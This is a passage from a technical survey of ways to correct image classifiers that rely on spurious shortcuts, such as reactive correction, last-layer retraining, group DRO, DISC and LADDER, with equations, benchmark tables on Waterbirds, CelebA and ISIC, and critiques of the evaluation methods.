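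*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) examines why this happens. It finds that clean pictures vary along the artifact's direction, contrary to P-ClArC's assumption. In ISIC, pale skin and white patches of skin strongly activate the vector for light reflections, so suppressing reflections also changes how the model represents pale skin.

They propose correcting only when necessary. A rule $r(x)$ lists the artifacts to remove from image $x$. If the list is empty, the features stay as they are. If it contains several artifacts with vectors $V=[v_1,\dots,v_k]$, the method removes them together:

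$$a'=a-V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}(a-z).$$

The rule can depend on the predicted class, on a detector for the artifact, or on both. For instance, it can remove hurdles only when the model predicts "horse", so that zebras keep their stripes. The table shows accuracy on clean pictures with both conditions. FunnyBirds is a set of computer-generated birds in which one of ten classes had ten different background objects as shortcuts. The ISIC test uses three naturally occurring artifacts: band-aids, skin markings and reflections.

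| Dataset | Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunnyBirds | ResNet-18 | 93.3 | 3.6 | 93.3 |
| FunnyBirds | VGG-16 | 91.8 | 4.6 | 91.8 |
| FunnyBirds | EfficientNet | 86.6 | 10.7 | 83.4 |
| ISIC | ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 |
| ISIC | VGG-16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| ISIC | EfficientNet | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 |

Reactive correction clearly preserves accuracy on clean pictures, but so would making no correction. The VGG-16's accuracy on FunnyBirds did not change after correction, either on clean pictures or on pictures with artifacts. The artifact pictures all seem to come from the class that the artifacts favour, so the test doesn't measure whether the artifacts still mislead the model about other birds. The evidence that the correction weakened the shortcut comes from relevance maps, where the artifacts' share of relevance fell from 5.2% to 4.4%.

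A harder test used ISIC pictures that all had a reflection added. Reactive correction with both conditions raised the VGG-16's accuracy from 20.1% to 27.4%, while P-ClArC raised it to 56.8%. On the other two networks, reactive correction did as well as or better than the uncorrected model, and P-ClArC did worse. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions can fail to trigger the correction when they should.

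Later work has tried to improve the vector instead of limiting when the correction acts. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) trains concept vectors to be perpendicular to one another. With such a vector for a timestamp, P-ClArC performed well on both clean pictures and pictures with the timestamp. However, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) still warns that methods that edit a model without retraining it can harm its predictions on clean pictures.

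### Editing a layer with a few cleaned pictures

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) correct a network without using a concept vector. They take an image with the artifact, make a copy without it, and edit the network so that it processes the original the way it already processes the copy.

A layer with weights $W$ turns an input $k$ into an output $Wk$. Let $k^*$ be the input that the artifact picture produces at this layer, and $v^*$ the output that the cleaned picture produces. The edit changes the weights to

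$$W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top},$$

where $C=KK^{\top}$ summarises the layer's usual inputs $K$, and optimisation chooses the vector $\Lambda$ so that $W'k^*$ comes close to $v^*$. Any other input $k$ now produces

$$W'k=Wk+\bigl(k^{*\top}C^{-1}k\bigr)\Lambda .$$

The output changes only to the extent that $k$ resembles $k^*$, and $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions that are common in ordinary pictures. The edit can therefore change the output for the artifact without affecting most other pictures.

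Previous methods of this kind always edited the same layer, usually the last convolutional one. Yang and colleagues calculate how much each layer contributes to the difference between the predictions for the two pictures. The contributions within each layer add up to the same total, so the layers can be compared. They edit the layer where the change would have the most effect, then repeat until the two predictions are close enough or overall accuracy has fallen too far. In tests on five ResNet-18s, the layer chosen this way was the best one for four.

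One test added a logo to half the training pictures of one class in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Another used the coloured patches already present in ISIC photographs, which Yang and colleagues covered with skin from elsewhere in the same photograph. For the class that the artifact accompanies, the table compares accuracy in per cent on pictures with and without it. A model that does not rely on the artifact should be equally accurate on both.

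| Method | CIFAR-10: without / with logo | ISIC: without / with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 94.4 / 100.0 | 61.5 / 87.5 |
| Fine-tuning, 20 cleaned pictures | 89.0 / 99.6 | 53.0 / 64.5 |
| P-ClArC, 20 cleaned pictures | 16.9 / 17.1 | not reported |
| A-ClArC, 20 cleaned pictures | 76.8 / 79.3 | 54.5 / 59.5 |
| Rectification, 20 (CIFAR-10) or 10 (ISIC) | 94.3 / 94.4 | 61.0 / 62.5 |

The gap alone is not enough to judge a method, since P-ClArC almost closed it by making both results much worse. Rectification closed it without losing accuracy on clean pictures, and on CIFAR-10 a single cleaned picture was enough to reduce the gap from 5.6 to 1.9 points.

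In a similar test on ImageNet, the gap fell from 10.4 to 2.1 points. Most of the accuracies are multiples of 1/48, which suggests the test used only 48 pictures. If so, the gap fell from five pictures to one.

After correction, the ISIC model recognises benign lesions with a patch much less often than before, and those without a patch no better. This is expected when a model loses a helpful clue and has nothing to replace it. The comparison doesn't include malignant lesions with patches, so it doesn't test for the dangerous mistake of calling a malignant lesion benign because of a patch.

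Yang and colleagues also trained a network with a backdoor pattern in several positions, then corrected it using one picture with the pattern at the bottom right. The edit reduced the pattern's success rate from 99.7% to 6.4% in that position and from over 99% to between 8.9% and 9.5% in three others, so its effect extended beyond the corner used for the correction.

On Waterbirds, editing a ResNet-34 with ten cleaned pictures raised its worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 69.2%, with almost no change in average accuracy. Fine-tuning with ten pictures reached 63.1%, and group DRO, which concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss, reached 63.6%. Group DRO's gain is surprisingly small for a method that uses the group labels of the training pictures, so this comparison may overstate rectification's advantage. A 6-point improvement from ten pictures is useful, but the background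 remains a much larger problem than a logo or a coloured patch.

### Strengthening a right concept or suppressing a wrong one

All these methods suppress something, and they need to know what it is. ASR has the opposite requirement.

| Method | What the user must supply |
|---|---|
| ASR | a description of what belongs to the class |
| Concept Distillation, to suppress a concept | example pictures of the misleading concept |
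| A-ClArC and P-ClArC | labels for which pictures contain the artifact |
| RR-ClArC | the same labels, and the affected class if only one needs correction |
| Reactive correction | the same labels, plus the affected classes or a detector |
| Attribution-guided rectification | at least one artifact picture and a cleaned copy |

Experiments with planted artifacts favour suppression because the experimenter already knows what to suppress. In practice, someone has to find the artifact first. Anders and colleagues find artifacts by clustering relevance maps, which groups pictures with similar evidence for a class so that a person can inspect each group. Delzer and Bender found that such automatic labelling struggles when the shortcut is complex or very few pictures lack it.

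*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) presents Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, a newer method that partly avoids this step. It generates a copy of a picture, altered just enough to change the model's prediction, and a person or another model judges whether the class really changed. If only the artifact changed, the method adds the copy to the training data with the picture's original label. The paper describes RR-ClArC as the previous state of the art. Delzer and Bender's 2026 comparison of five methods also ranked Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation as the most consistently effective, though Bender is one of its developers.

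The difference between suppressing shortcuts and strengthening the right concept grows when there are several shortcuts. Suppose the pictures in the waterbird example also have a watermark, with a value of +1 for most waterbirds and −1 for most landbirds, and the model has weights of 1 for the bird, 3 for water and 3 for the watermark. With only the water suppressed, the model misclassifies a waterbird without the watermark, which scores 2 − 3 = −1. Further fine-tuning could even increase the weight on the watermark, since it still predicts the label in the training data. If the weight on the bird were raised from 1 to 4 instead, the model would classify every combination correctly, because even a waterbird on land without a watermark would score 8 − 3 − 3 = 2. This would work without anyone knowing about either shortcut.

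This is the best argument for strengthening concepts, but strengthening them requires a large increase in the right weight and a concept vector that contains neither the water nor the watermark. The FunnyBirds results show that suppression also has difficulty with several shortcuts, because removing each direction with P-ClArC can also remove useful features.

Huang and colleagues did not test ASR on a planted artifact, although the test would be simple. If half of the tench pictures had a timestamp, a clean concept vector for the fish would activate equally on both halves, and the pictures without a timestamp would keep 50% of the weight. Even if those pictures activated the vector 0.3 more strongly on average, their share would rise to only about 57%. Most of any improvement would therefore have to come from the classifier giving more weight to the fish, while the timestamp still influenced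 the prediction.

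## Worst-group tests of retraining

Nobody appears to have published a worst-group accuracy for ASR, but many exist for methods that retrain a classifier on better-balanced data. One of these methods, last-layer retraining, changes the same parameters as ASR and chooses its data by group. Its results indicate how much a new final layer can reduce a classifier's reliance on a shortcut.

### The protocol and its datasets

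Researchers train a classifier on skewed data and choose settings, such as the learning rate, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. They then report worst-group and average accuracy on a test set. Most use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They usually test on Waterbirds and CelebA, and often on MetaShift too.

In CelebA, the celebrity faces with gender as the shortcut, the two classes are blond hair and any other colour. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list the group sizes:

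| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not blond, woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Not blond, man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond, woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond, man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

About 24% of the women in the training set are blond but only 2% of the men, so the shortcut is mainly to treat a man's face as strong evidence against blond hair. A woman's face is only weak evidence about hair color. A classifier that got every blond man wrong and everyone else right would have an average accuracy of 99.1%. This correlation was already in the photos, whereas the one between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds was created deliberately.

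MetaShift is a collection of everyday photographs labelled with their contexts, from which researchers build their own tests. In a common version, most cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors. Luo and colleagues train on 550 pictures of cats on beds or sofas and 474 of dogs on benches or bikes. No cat sits on a bench in these pictures, so reweighting them can't remove the correlation between animal and setting. *$A^2$* (2026) uses contexts at test time that never occur in training. Two results on "MetaShift" may therefore come from different tests.

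### Group DRO and Just Train Twice

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so the 56 waterbirds on land hardly matter. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues developed, minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $\ell$ is the loss on one image. During training, each group has a weight that rises when the group's loss is high. If waterbirds on land have a loss of 1.2 and the other groups 0.1, the updates soon concentrate on that group, until another group has a higher loss.

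Group DRO requires a group label for every training image. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, adds that the method can overfit small groups and needs strong regularisation. A large network can memorise 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. Its loss on them then falls to almost zero, so group DRO does not give them more weight, even if the network still misclassifies new pictures of waterbirds on land.

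*Just Train Twice* (JTT) works without group labels for the training images. It trains one model normally, then trains a second with more weight on the training images the first got wrong. The hope is that these are mostly images that contradict the shortcut. If they were exactly the 240 minority images of Waterbirds, a weight of 19 would balance the backgrounds almost perfectly in both classes, since 56 × 19 = 1,064 and 184 × 19 = 3,496.

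JTT regularises its first model because a model that classified every training image correctly, as Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 did, would leave no mistakes to learn from. JTT uses group labels on the validation set to choose how much to regularise the first model and how much weight to give its mistakes.

### The logit correction loss

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*, adjust the logits during training instead of weighting the images. Let $\hat P(y,a)$ be the estimated share of training images with class $y$ and shortcut value $a$. With two classes, the loss for an image of class $y$ is

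$$\mathcal{L}=\log\Bigl(1+\exp\bigl(h_{y'}-h_y+\ln\tfrac{\hat P(y',a)}{\hat P(y,a)}\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $y'$ is the other class and $h_y$ and $h_{y'}$ are the logits. For a waterbird on land, the last term is ln(3,498/56) ≈ 4.1. Its waterbird logit must exceed the landbird logit by 4.1 to get the loss that ordinary training would assign to a tie. For a landbird on land the term is −4.1, so the image gets a low loss even if the bird contributes little. The correction supplies what the background alone would predict, and the network has to learn the rest from the bird. At test time, the correction is absent.

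The method uses no concepts and no group labels for the training images. To estimate the group shares, Liu and colleagues train a second network that is deliberately more biased. Its loss multiplies each image's usual gradient by $p^q$, where $p$ is the probability of the right class and $q$ is 0.8 on Waterbirds. This multiplier is almost six times as large at $p=0.9$ as at $p=0.1$, so the easy images, which mostly fit the shortcut, dominate. When the biased network predicts "waterbird", the method assumes that the background is water. That assumption can be wrong if the network relies on something other than the background.

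Liu and colleagues prove that minimising the loss maximises the average of the group accuracies if each image has a single shortcut value and the estimated shares are correct. But once the margins are large, the loss for a waterbird on land is roughly $62.5\,e^{-(h_y-h_{y'})}$, the same as if the image had a weight of 62.5. The correction should therefore fade in very long training, as the effect of image weights does. It had not faded in their experiments, where minority images ended up with larger margins than majority images, the reverse of what happens in ordinary training.

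They also blend each apparent minority image with a majority image of the same class to make the minority groups more varied. On the BFFHQ faces, a classifier trained the ordinary way got 56.9% of the minority group right, one trained with the logit correction got 66.5%, and one trained with both techniques got 69.7%.

### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko and colleagues keep the ordinary biased classifier and replace only its final layer. They call the method deep feature reweighting. It has four steps:

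1. Train the whole network on the skewed training set in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the final layer and compute the feature vectors of the validation images.
3. Keep all images of the smallest validation group and draw equally many at random from each other group. This gives 4 × 133 = 532 images for Waterbirds and 4 × 182 = 728 for CelebA.
4. Fit a new linear classifier to these features. Repeat the last two steps ten times with fresh random draws and average the weights.

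A ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features, far more than there are images, so the new layer could easily overfit. Kirichenko and colleagues add an $\ell_1$ penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 87.7% to 92.9%. Averaging three fits instead of using one raised it on CelebA from 85% to 88.6%.

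The table shows worst-group and average test accuracy in per cent. All results date from 2022 or earlier and use a ResNet-50. The logit correction results come from Liu and colleagues, whose Waterbirds baseline was only 62.9%. The rest come from Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Method | Group labels for training | Group labels for tuning | Waterbirds: worst / average | CelebA: worst / average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
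| Ordinary training | none | none | 74.9 / 98.1 | 46.9 / 95.3 |
| JTT | none | validation set | 86.7 / 93.3 | 81.1 / 88.0 |
| Logit correction | none | not listed in the comparison | 90.5 / not reported | 88.1 / not reported |
| Group DRO | every training image | validation set | 91.4 / 93.5 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | validation set only | validation set | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 |

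Last-layer retraining matches group DRO without group labels for the training set. It lowers average accuracy by about four points on both datasets, as expected when the average is weighted by the group sizes of the skewed training set.

### Evidence that the backbone already has the right features

A linear layer can't create a feature that the backbone doesn't compute. So if a new final layer recovers most of the lost accuracy, the feature vector must already have contained the information about the bird, and the old layer must have weighted it badly.

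Kirichenko and colleagues removed every minority image from the backbone's training data. After ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA. They then fitted a new final layer to balanced groups, including the withheld images, which raised worst-group accuracy to 89.9% and 89.0%. The backbone's training on these datasets had included no waterbirds on land or blond men, but its features were good enough to classify them.

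A test with coloured digits gave a similar result. When 99.5% of the training digits had the colour associated with their class, the ordinary model's worst-group accuracy was 0%, and a new final layer raised it to 80.4%. The network had therefore learned the shapes far better than its predictions suggested, though less well than a model trained without the correlation, which reached 94.5%.

For Waterbirds, the useful features come largely from pretraining on ImageNet rather than from the skewed data. A new final layer reached 88.7% on an ImageNet backbone that had never been trained on Waterbirds, but only 53.9% on a backbone trained on Waterbirds from a random start. On CelebA, the network did learn to recognise blond hair from data in which blond men were rare. A backbone trained from scratch on those faces gave 85.0%, while the ImageNet features alone gave 73.1%.

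When Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last block of layers from scratch on the balanced validation images, worst-group accuracy fell to 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA. When they retrained every layer from scratch, it was 35.6% on Waterbirds. A few hundred balanced images are enough to reweight good features the network already has, but too few to learn those features from scratch.

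ASR changes only the final layer, which is not a serious limitation on these datasets. If ASR fails to weaken a shortcut, the cause is therefore more likely to be how it chooses and weights its images.

### Why held-out images serve better

ASR uses the images that the backbone was trained on, while last-layer retraining normally uses new ones. Kirichenko and colleagues compared several combinations. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

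| Images for the final layer | How the groups are balanced | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | drawing rare groups more often | 76.5 | 56.1 |
| Training | equal-sized subsets | 90.2 | 80.7 |
| Validation | drawing rare groups more often | 89.2 | 67.7 |
| Validation | equal-sized subsets | 92.9 | 88.3 |

Retraining on held-out images works better in every comparison. The backbone has already adapted to the minority images in the training set and may recognise some of them by incidental details, such as a particular branch behind one waterbird. A final layer fitted to these features can use those details to separate the groups, but new images lack them. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the features and found that minority training images had different features from minority test images, while the features of held-out images matched those of the test images.

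The experiment without minority images supports this explanation on CelebA. When the backbone had not seen the blond men, the same training images became much more useful for the final layer, and worst-group accuracy rose from 80.7% to 89.0%. On Waterbirds, excluding the minority images from the backbone's training made almost no difference (90.2% and 89.9%).

The experiment in the first row of the table is the closest published one to ASR. It retrains only the final layer, using the original training images and giving some of them more influence. Drawing an image more often has the same average effect as giving it a larger weight. The experiment gave the rare groups as much influence as the common ones, far more than ASR's weights could give them. Yet worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by only 1.6 points over ordinary training, which is less than the spread between training runs. ASR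 could still help by strengthening the wanted concept within each group, but its effect on the balance between groups is unlikely to matter much.

Equal-sized subsets probably work better because they remove most of the majority images. When a final layer can classify every image correctly, a majority image still helps determine the boundary even if its weight is small. The subset method also uses the $\ell_1$ penalty and averages ten fits, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of discarding images.

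### Group balance matters most

Some researchers found that last-layer retraining helped even when the held-out images were as skewed as the training set, which suggested that unseen images were valuable in themselves. Hill and colleagues first suspected that this was because training collapses the features of each class to a single point dominated by the majority group, and new images avoid this collapse. But they found no such collapse, even after training for more than three times the usual number of steps.

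They then varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately for ordinary training and for retraining the final layer, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining the final layer gave a clear improvement only when its images were better balanced than the original training set. Without balancing, it did no better than ordinary training on all the data. This is consistent with the results of Kirichenko and colleagues, who compared old and new images after balancing both.

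Hill and colleagues' explanation also covers automatic feature reweighting (AFR), a method from 2023 that needs no group labels to fit the final layer. Apart from a correction for class size, AFR gives each held-out image a weight proportional to

$$\exp\bigl(-\gamma\,\hat p(x)\bigr),$$

where $\hat p(x)$ is the probability that the ordinary model assigned to the right class and $\gamma$ is a setting. ASR's weights have almost the same form, $\exp(a_C(x))$, but depend on how well an image matches a description. AFR's depend on the model's mistakes, which tend to be minority images. If $\gamma$ were 4, a waterbird on land with a probability of 0.2 would count 20 times as much as a waterbird on water with 0.95.

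Hill and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that retraining on fully balanced groups is probably an upper limit for any last-layer method that doesn't use group labels. If so, the limit applies to ASR too. They note that equal groups are not always the best choice, and they leave open how the final layer shifts its weight from the shortcut to the right features.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

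Newer papers still use these methods as baselines. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) includes a separate comparison with early-stopped group DRO, described there as the most competitive variant. Hill and colleagues write that retraining on balanced groups still performs best among last-layer methods.

Papers from 2026 claim better results on some datasets. *HSFM* (2026), which uses hard examples to guide changes in feature space, reports the best results in its comparison on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it claims to beat only the methods that don't use group labels during training. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still sorts its competitors by whether they use group labels for training, validation or both.

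Stronger backbones have not eliminated the problem either. *$A^2$* uses a small vision transformer to locate the object and compares this method with a linear layer trained on full-image features from ViT-G, a very large vision transformer. The method had higher worst-group accuracy on three of five benchmarks, and the linear layer did at least as well on the other two.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

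Methods that claim to work without group labels often need them for tuning. JTT, for example, uses the group labels of all 1,199 validation images in Waterbirds and all 19,867 in CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should also train on them, as last-layer retraining does. When they varied only the settings of ordinary training, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, while its average accuracy stayed between 94.4% and 98.1%. A new method can therefore look much better or worse depending on how carefully the baseline was tuned.

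Pretraining inflates the Waterbirds results. ImageNet contains many bird species, so a network pretrained on it needs to learn little about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a result of 89.1% from ordinary training on a balanced subset of Waterbirds with only 224 images, 56 per group. Success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that retraining would work for objects the backbone has never seen, such as an unusual kind of medical scan. But most people who build an image classifier start from a pretrained network, so the test is realistic in that respect.

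The smallest groups make close rankings unreliable. If a model classifies 80% of CelebA's 180 blond men correctly, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{180}}\approx0.058,$$

or about 6 points. Group DRO's lead over last-layer retraining on CelebA, 88.9% against 88.3%, amounts to one man. Comparing two methods on the same images removes some of this uncertainty, but the spread between training runs, which papers usually report, leaves it out altogether. MetaShift has a similar problem in tuning. *HSFM* reports only 81 validation images, so if these divide evenly among four groups, one picture changes a group's accuracy by about 5 points.

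Hill and colleagues mention that some Waterbirds labels are also wrong, but they report results with the standard labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results with corrected labels as well.

The main argument for these benchmarks is that average accuracy hides failures on small groups, which is why Vitry and colleagues consider it unreliable on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy also gives a useful guarantee. If the groups occur in new proportions $p_g$, then

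$$\sum_g p_g\,\text{Acc}_g\;\ge\;\min_g\text{Acc}_g,$$

so a model with 90% worst-group accuracy stays at or above 90% for any mixture of the same groups. The guarantee assumes that each group keeps the same kind of images. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed which species made up the minority group in Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably.

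The benchmarks can also detect large effects. On CelebA, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. If blond men were the worst group both times, the retrained model correctly classified about 75 more of the 180, far more than chance could explain.

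## Worst-group tests of concept-based fixes

Last-layer retraining does well on worst-group benchmarks, but someone first has to label the groups. Several concept-based methods try to avoid some or all of this labelling. They rely on a person, a language model or a statistical measure to identify misleading concepts, then change the training images, the classifier's list of concepts, or the features. Their results on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift allow a comparison with retraining. Huang and colleagues report no such results for ASR, but one of these papers includes a variant that weights images almost as ASR does.

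### Blending shortcuts into the other classes

*Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) introduces DISC, a method that finds shortcuts by looking for concepts whose influence varies across parts of the training set. It then blends pictures of those concepts into images from the other classes. For example, a bed can be a shortcut for recognizing cats because it appears in only some cat pictures, while a cat's shape is the same on a bed as on a desk.

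DISC needs pictures of every concept it might consider. Wu and colleagues used an image generator to make 200 pictures for each of 224 concepts, such as "bamboo", "wrinkled" and "bed", and trained ordinary concept vectors on them. The method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way and use its features and predictions to cluster the images of each class. One cluster from each class makes up an "environment".
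2. For each environment $j$, compute the gradient $M_{j,k}$ of the average loss with respect to the final-layer weights of class $k$. The product $v_i\cdot M_{j,k}$ measures how much the images in this environment would change the weight of class $k$ along concept $i$.
3. Compute the variance of this product across environments, $S_i=\operatorname{Var}_j(v_i\cdot M_{j,k})$, for the class $k$ most strongly associated with the concept.
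4. Draw concept pictures with a probability proportional to $S_i$ and blend them into training images of the other classes, whose labels stay the same.

DISC repeats steps 2 to 4 in every epoch, since the model can pick up new shortcuts as it trains.

Suppose that, for the cat class, the product for "bed" is 0.9 in one of two environments and 0.1 in the other, while the product for "whiskers" is 0.5 in both. The variance is 0.16 for "bed" and zero for "whiskers". DISC therefore blends beds into dog pictures so that a bed no longer predicts a cat.

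Features that truly identify a class can also vary between environments. A duck's webbed feet are visible in some pictures and under water in others, so DISC could mistake them for a shortcut. Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting the categories of concept DISC may consider. For Waterbirds they allowed colours, textures and nature, which rules out parts of the bird. Whoever chooses the categories needs some idea of what the shortcut might be, but doesn't need to name it exactly. When Wu and colleagues deleted "bamboo" and "forest" from the list of concepts, DISC picked "canopy", "ground" and "plant" instead, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

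The table shows worst-group and average accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50.

| Method | Waterbirds: worst / average | MetaShift: worst / average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7 / 97.0 | 62.1 / 72.9 |
| More weight on small groups | 76.2 / 96.3 | 60.5 / 72.1 |
| JTT | 86.7 / 93.3 | 64.6 / 74.4 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 / 91.8 | 66.0 / 73.6 |
| DISC | 88.7 / 93.8 | 73.5 / 75.5 |

DISC has a clear lead on MetaShift. As in Luo and colleagues' version, the training set contains no images of dogs on beds for group DRO to emphasise, but DISC can approximate them by blending images. The test images all show animals with shelves.

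On Waterbirds, DISC does slightly worse than group DRO, even though it also uses group labels there to give small groups extra weight, because the group sizes are so unequal. The choice of concepts also matters less on Waterbirds than on MetaShift. When Wu and colleagues blended in randomly chosen concept pictures, worst-group accuracy was still 85.9% on Waterbirds, but only 64.5% on MetaShift.

### A close relative of ASR

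Wu and colleagues also tried weighting images instead of blending them. In this variant, an image of a given class has the weight

$$\omega(x)=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i P_i\,\max\bigl(0,\cos(f(x),v_i)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $P_i$ is the share of concept $i$ in the total sensitivity $S$ for that class. Like ASR, it puts the cosine between an image and a concept vector into an exponential. The sign is reversed because these concepts are suspected shortcuts, so an image counts for less the more strongly it shows them.

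These weights have a narrow range for the same reason as ASR's. The shares $P_i$ add up to 1 and no cosine exceeds 1, so one image can count at most $e\approx2.7$ times as much as another. The table shows worst-group accuracy. FMoW contains satellite photographs grouped by world region.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Weighting by concepts | DISC (same comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 81.4 | 88.7 |
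| MetaShift | 62.1 | 62.5 | 72.6 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 32.0 | 36.1 |

The weights made almost no difference on MetaShift and FMoW. The gain on Waterbirds is large, but if this variant also gave the small groups extra weight, as full DISC does, most of the gain probably came from that, since extra weight alone reaches 76.2%.

This is the closest published evidence on whether weights like ASR's can weaken a shortcut, and it is discouraging, even though the variant has the advantage of targeting the suspected shortcuts directly. ASR might also help in a way this evidence doesn't test, since images that clearly show the right concept may teach the final layer to rely on that concept more.

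### Asking a language model what the failures lack

DISC can only find concepts on its list. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, use a language model to propose them instead. They first map the classifier's features into CLIP's space with the linear map of Moayeri and colleagues, here called $\pi$. For each class, they then subtract the average of the misclassified images from the average of the correctly classified ones:

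$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{correct}}\,\pi(f(x))-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{wrong}}\,\pi(f(x)).$$

This vector points towards features that the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack. LADDER retrieves the 200 image captions that best match it. The captions for waterbirds describe gulls on docks and ducks in the ocean, and those for landbirds describe birds on branches in bamboo forests.

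GPT-4o receives the captions but not the images. It lists attributes that the classifier may depend on and writes five test sentences for each one. LADDER scores every image against these sentences and checks whether the classifier makes more mistakes on images that lack the attribute. For example, one classifier recognised 97.3% of waterbirds in flight but only 68.6% of the others.

LADDER repairs the classifier with a form of last-layer retraining that uses the scores instead of human group labels. For each attribute, it marks held-out images as having the attribute or not, draws a balanced set and fits a new last layer. For a new image, it uses the layer whose attribute best matches the image.

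Captions can also describe relations that a list of single words would miss. Ghosh and colleagues planted a shortcut by placing a yellow box to the left of a red box in 95% of the training pictures of one class. From the captions, GPT-4o correctly identified that the classifier relied on the boxes' positions.

The table shows worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
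|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1 | 62.2 |
| JTT | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 88.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | 88.2 | 87.1 |
| LADDER | 91.4 | 88.9 |

LADDER's average accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA. Its machine-made labels beat the human labels used in last-layer retraining, which is surprising and would contradict Hill and colleagues' suggestion that balanced retraining with group labels is an upper limit. But last-layer retraining did worse here than in Kirichenko and colleagues' own paper, where its worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. Compared with those figures, LADDER is 1.5 points behind on Waterbirds and 0.6 points ahead on CelebA, a lead of about one photo of a blond man. With more expensive captions from GPT-4o, LADDER reached 93.1% and 90.3%. It therefore roughly matches last-layer retraining without anyone labelling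 groups, which is a good result.

The vector $\Delta$ doesn't separate shortcuts from good evidence. If the classifier recognises waterbirds best when the bill is clearly visible, the bill will also show up in the captions. Balancing the data by that attribute could then teach the new layer to rely less on the bill. Ghosh and colleagues want domain experts to check the proposed attributes before the repair, and acknowledge that this makes the process partly subjective.

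### Why deleting a concept is not enough

An ordinary classifier has no list of concepts that a user could edit, but a concept bottleneck model does, because it computes its logits from the concept scores $c_j(x)$ alone:

$$h_k(x)=\sum_j w_{kj}\,c_j(x)+b_k .$$

Training a concept bottleneck model from scratch usually requires images with concept labels. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model avoids this by starting from a trained backbone. It computes each concept score by comparing the image's features with a concept vector or a CLIP text vector, then fits a linear layer with mostly zero weights. Users can see which concepts count towards a class. They can correct a wrong score for one image, or delete a concept for all images by setting its weights to zero.

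*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests how well deletion works and gives two reasons why it can fail. The model may have relied so heavily on the deleted concept that it can't manage without it. Suppose "seabird bill" scores +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, "lake" scores 1 on water and 0 on land, and the waterbird logit is

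$$1\cdot\text{bill}+4\cdot\text{lake}-2 .$$

A waterbird on water gets a logit of 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 and a landbird on land gets −1 − 2 = −3, so the model classifies the two large groups correctly. It misclassifies the two small groups, because a waterbird on land gets 1 − 2 = −1 and a landbird on water gets −1 + 4 − 2 = 1. If a user deletes "lake", the logit is −1 for every waterbird and −3 for every landbird, so the model calls every bird a landbird, although the bill alone would be enough to tell them apart.

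The concepts that remain after users remove some may carry the same information. In one post-hoc model, the five most important concepts for landbirds included "forest" and "tree". After users removed the background concepts and the model underwent ordinary retraining, "bamboo" was in the top five. Similarly, a model that classified cats partly by "bookcase" switched to "bedroom". The retraining data still contained the spurious correlation, so any concept related to the background remained useful.

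### From flagged concepts to image weights

CBDebug, the method from the same paper, therefore changes the retraining data as well. It weights the images so that the model's scores for the flagged concepts are independent of the class. Nobody has to label individual images, because an image's score for "lake" estimates how much lake it contains.

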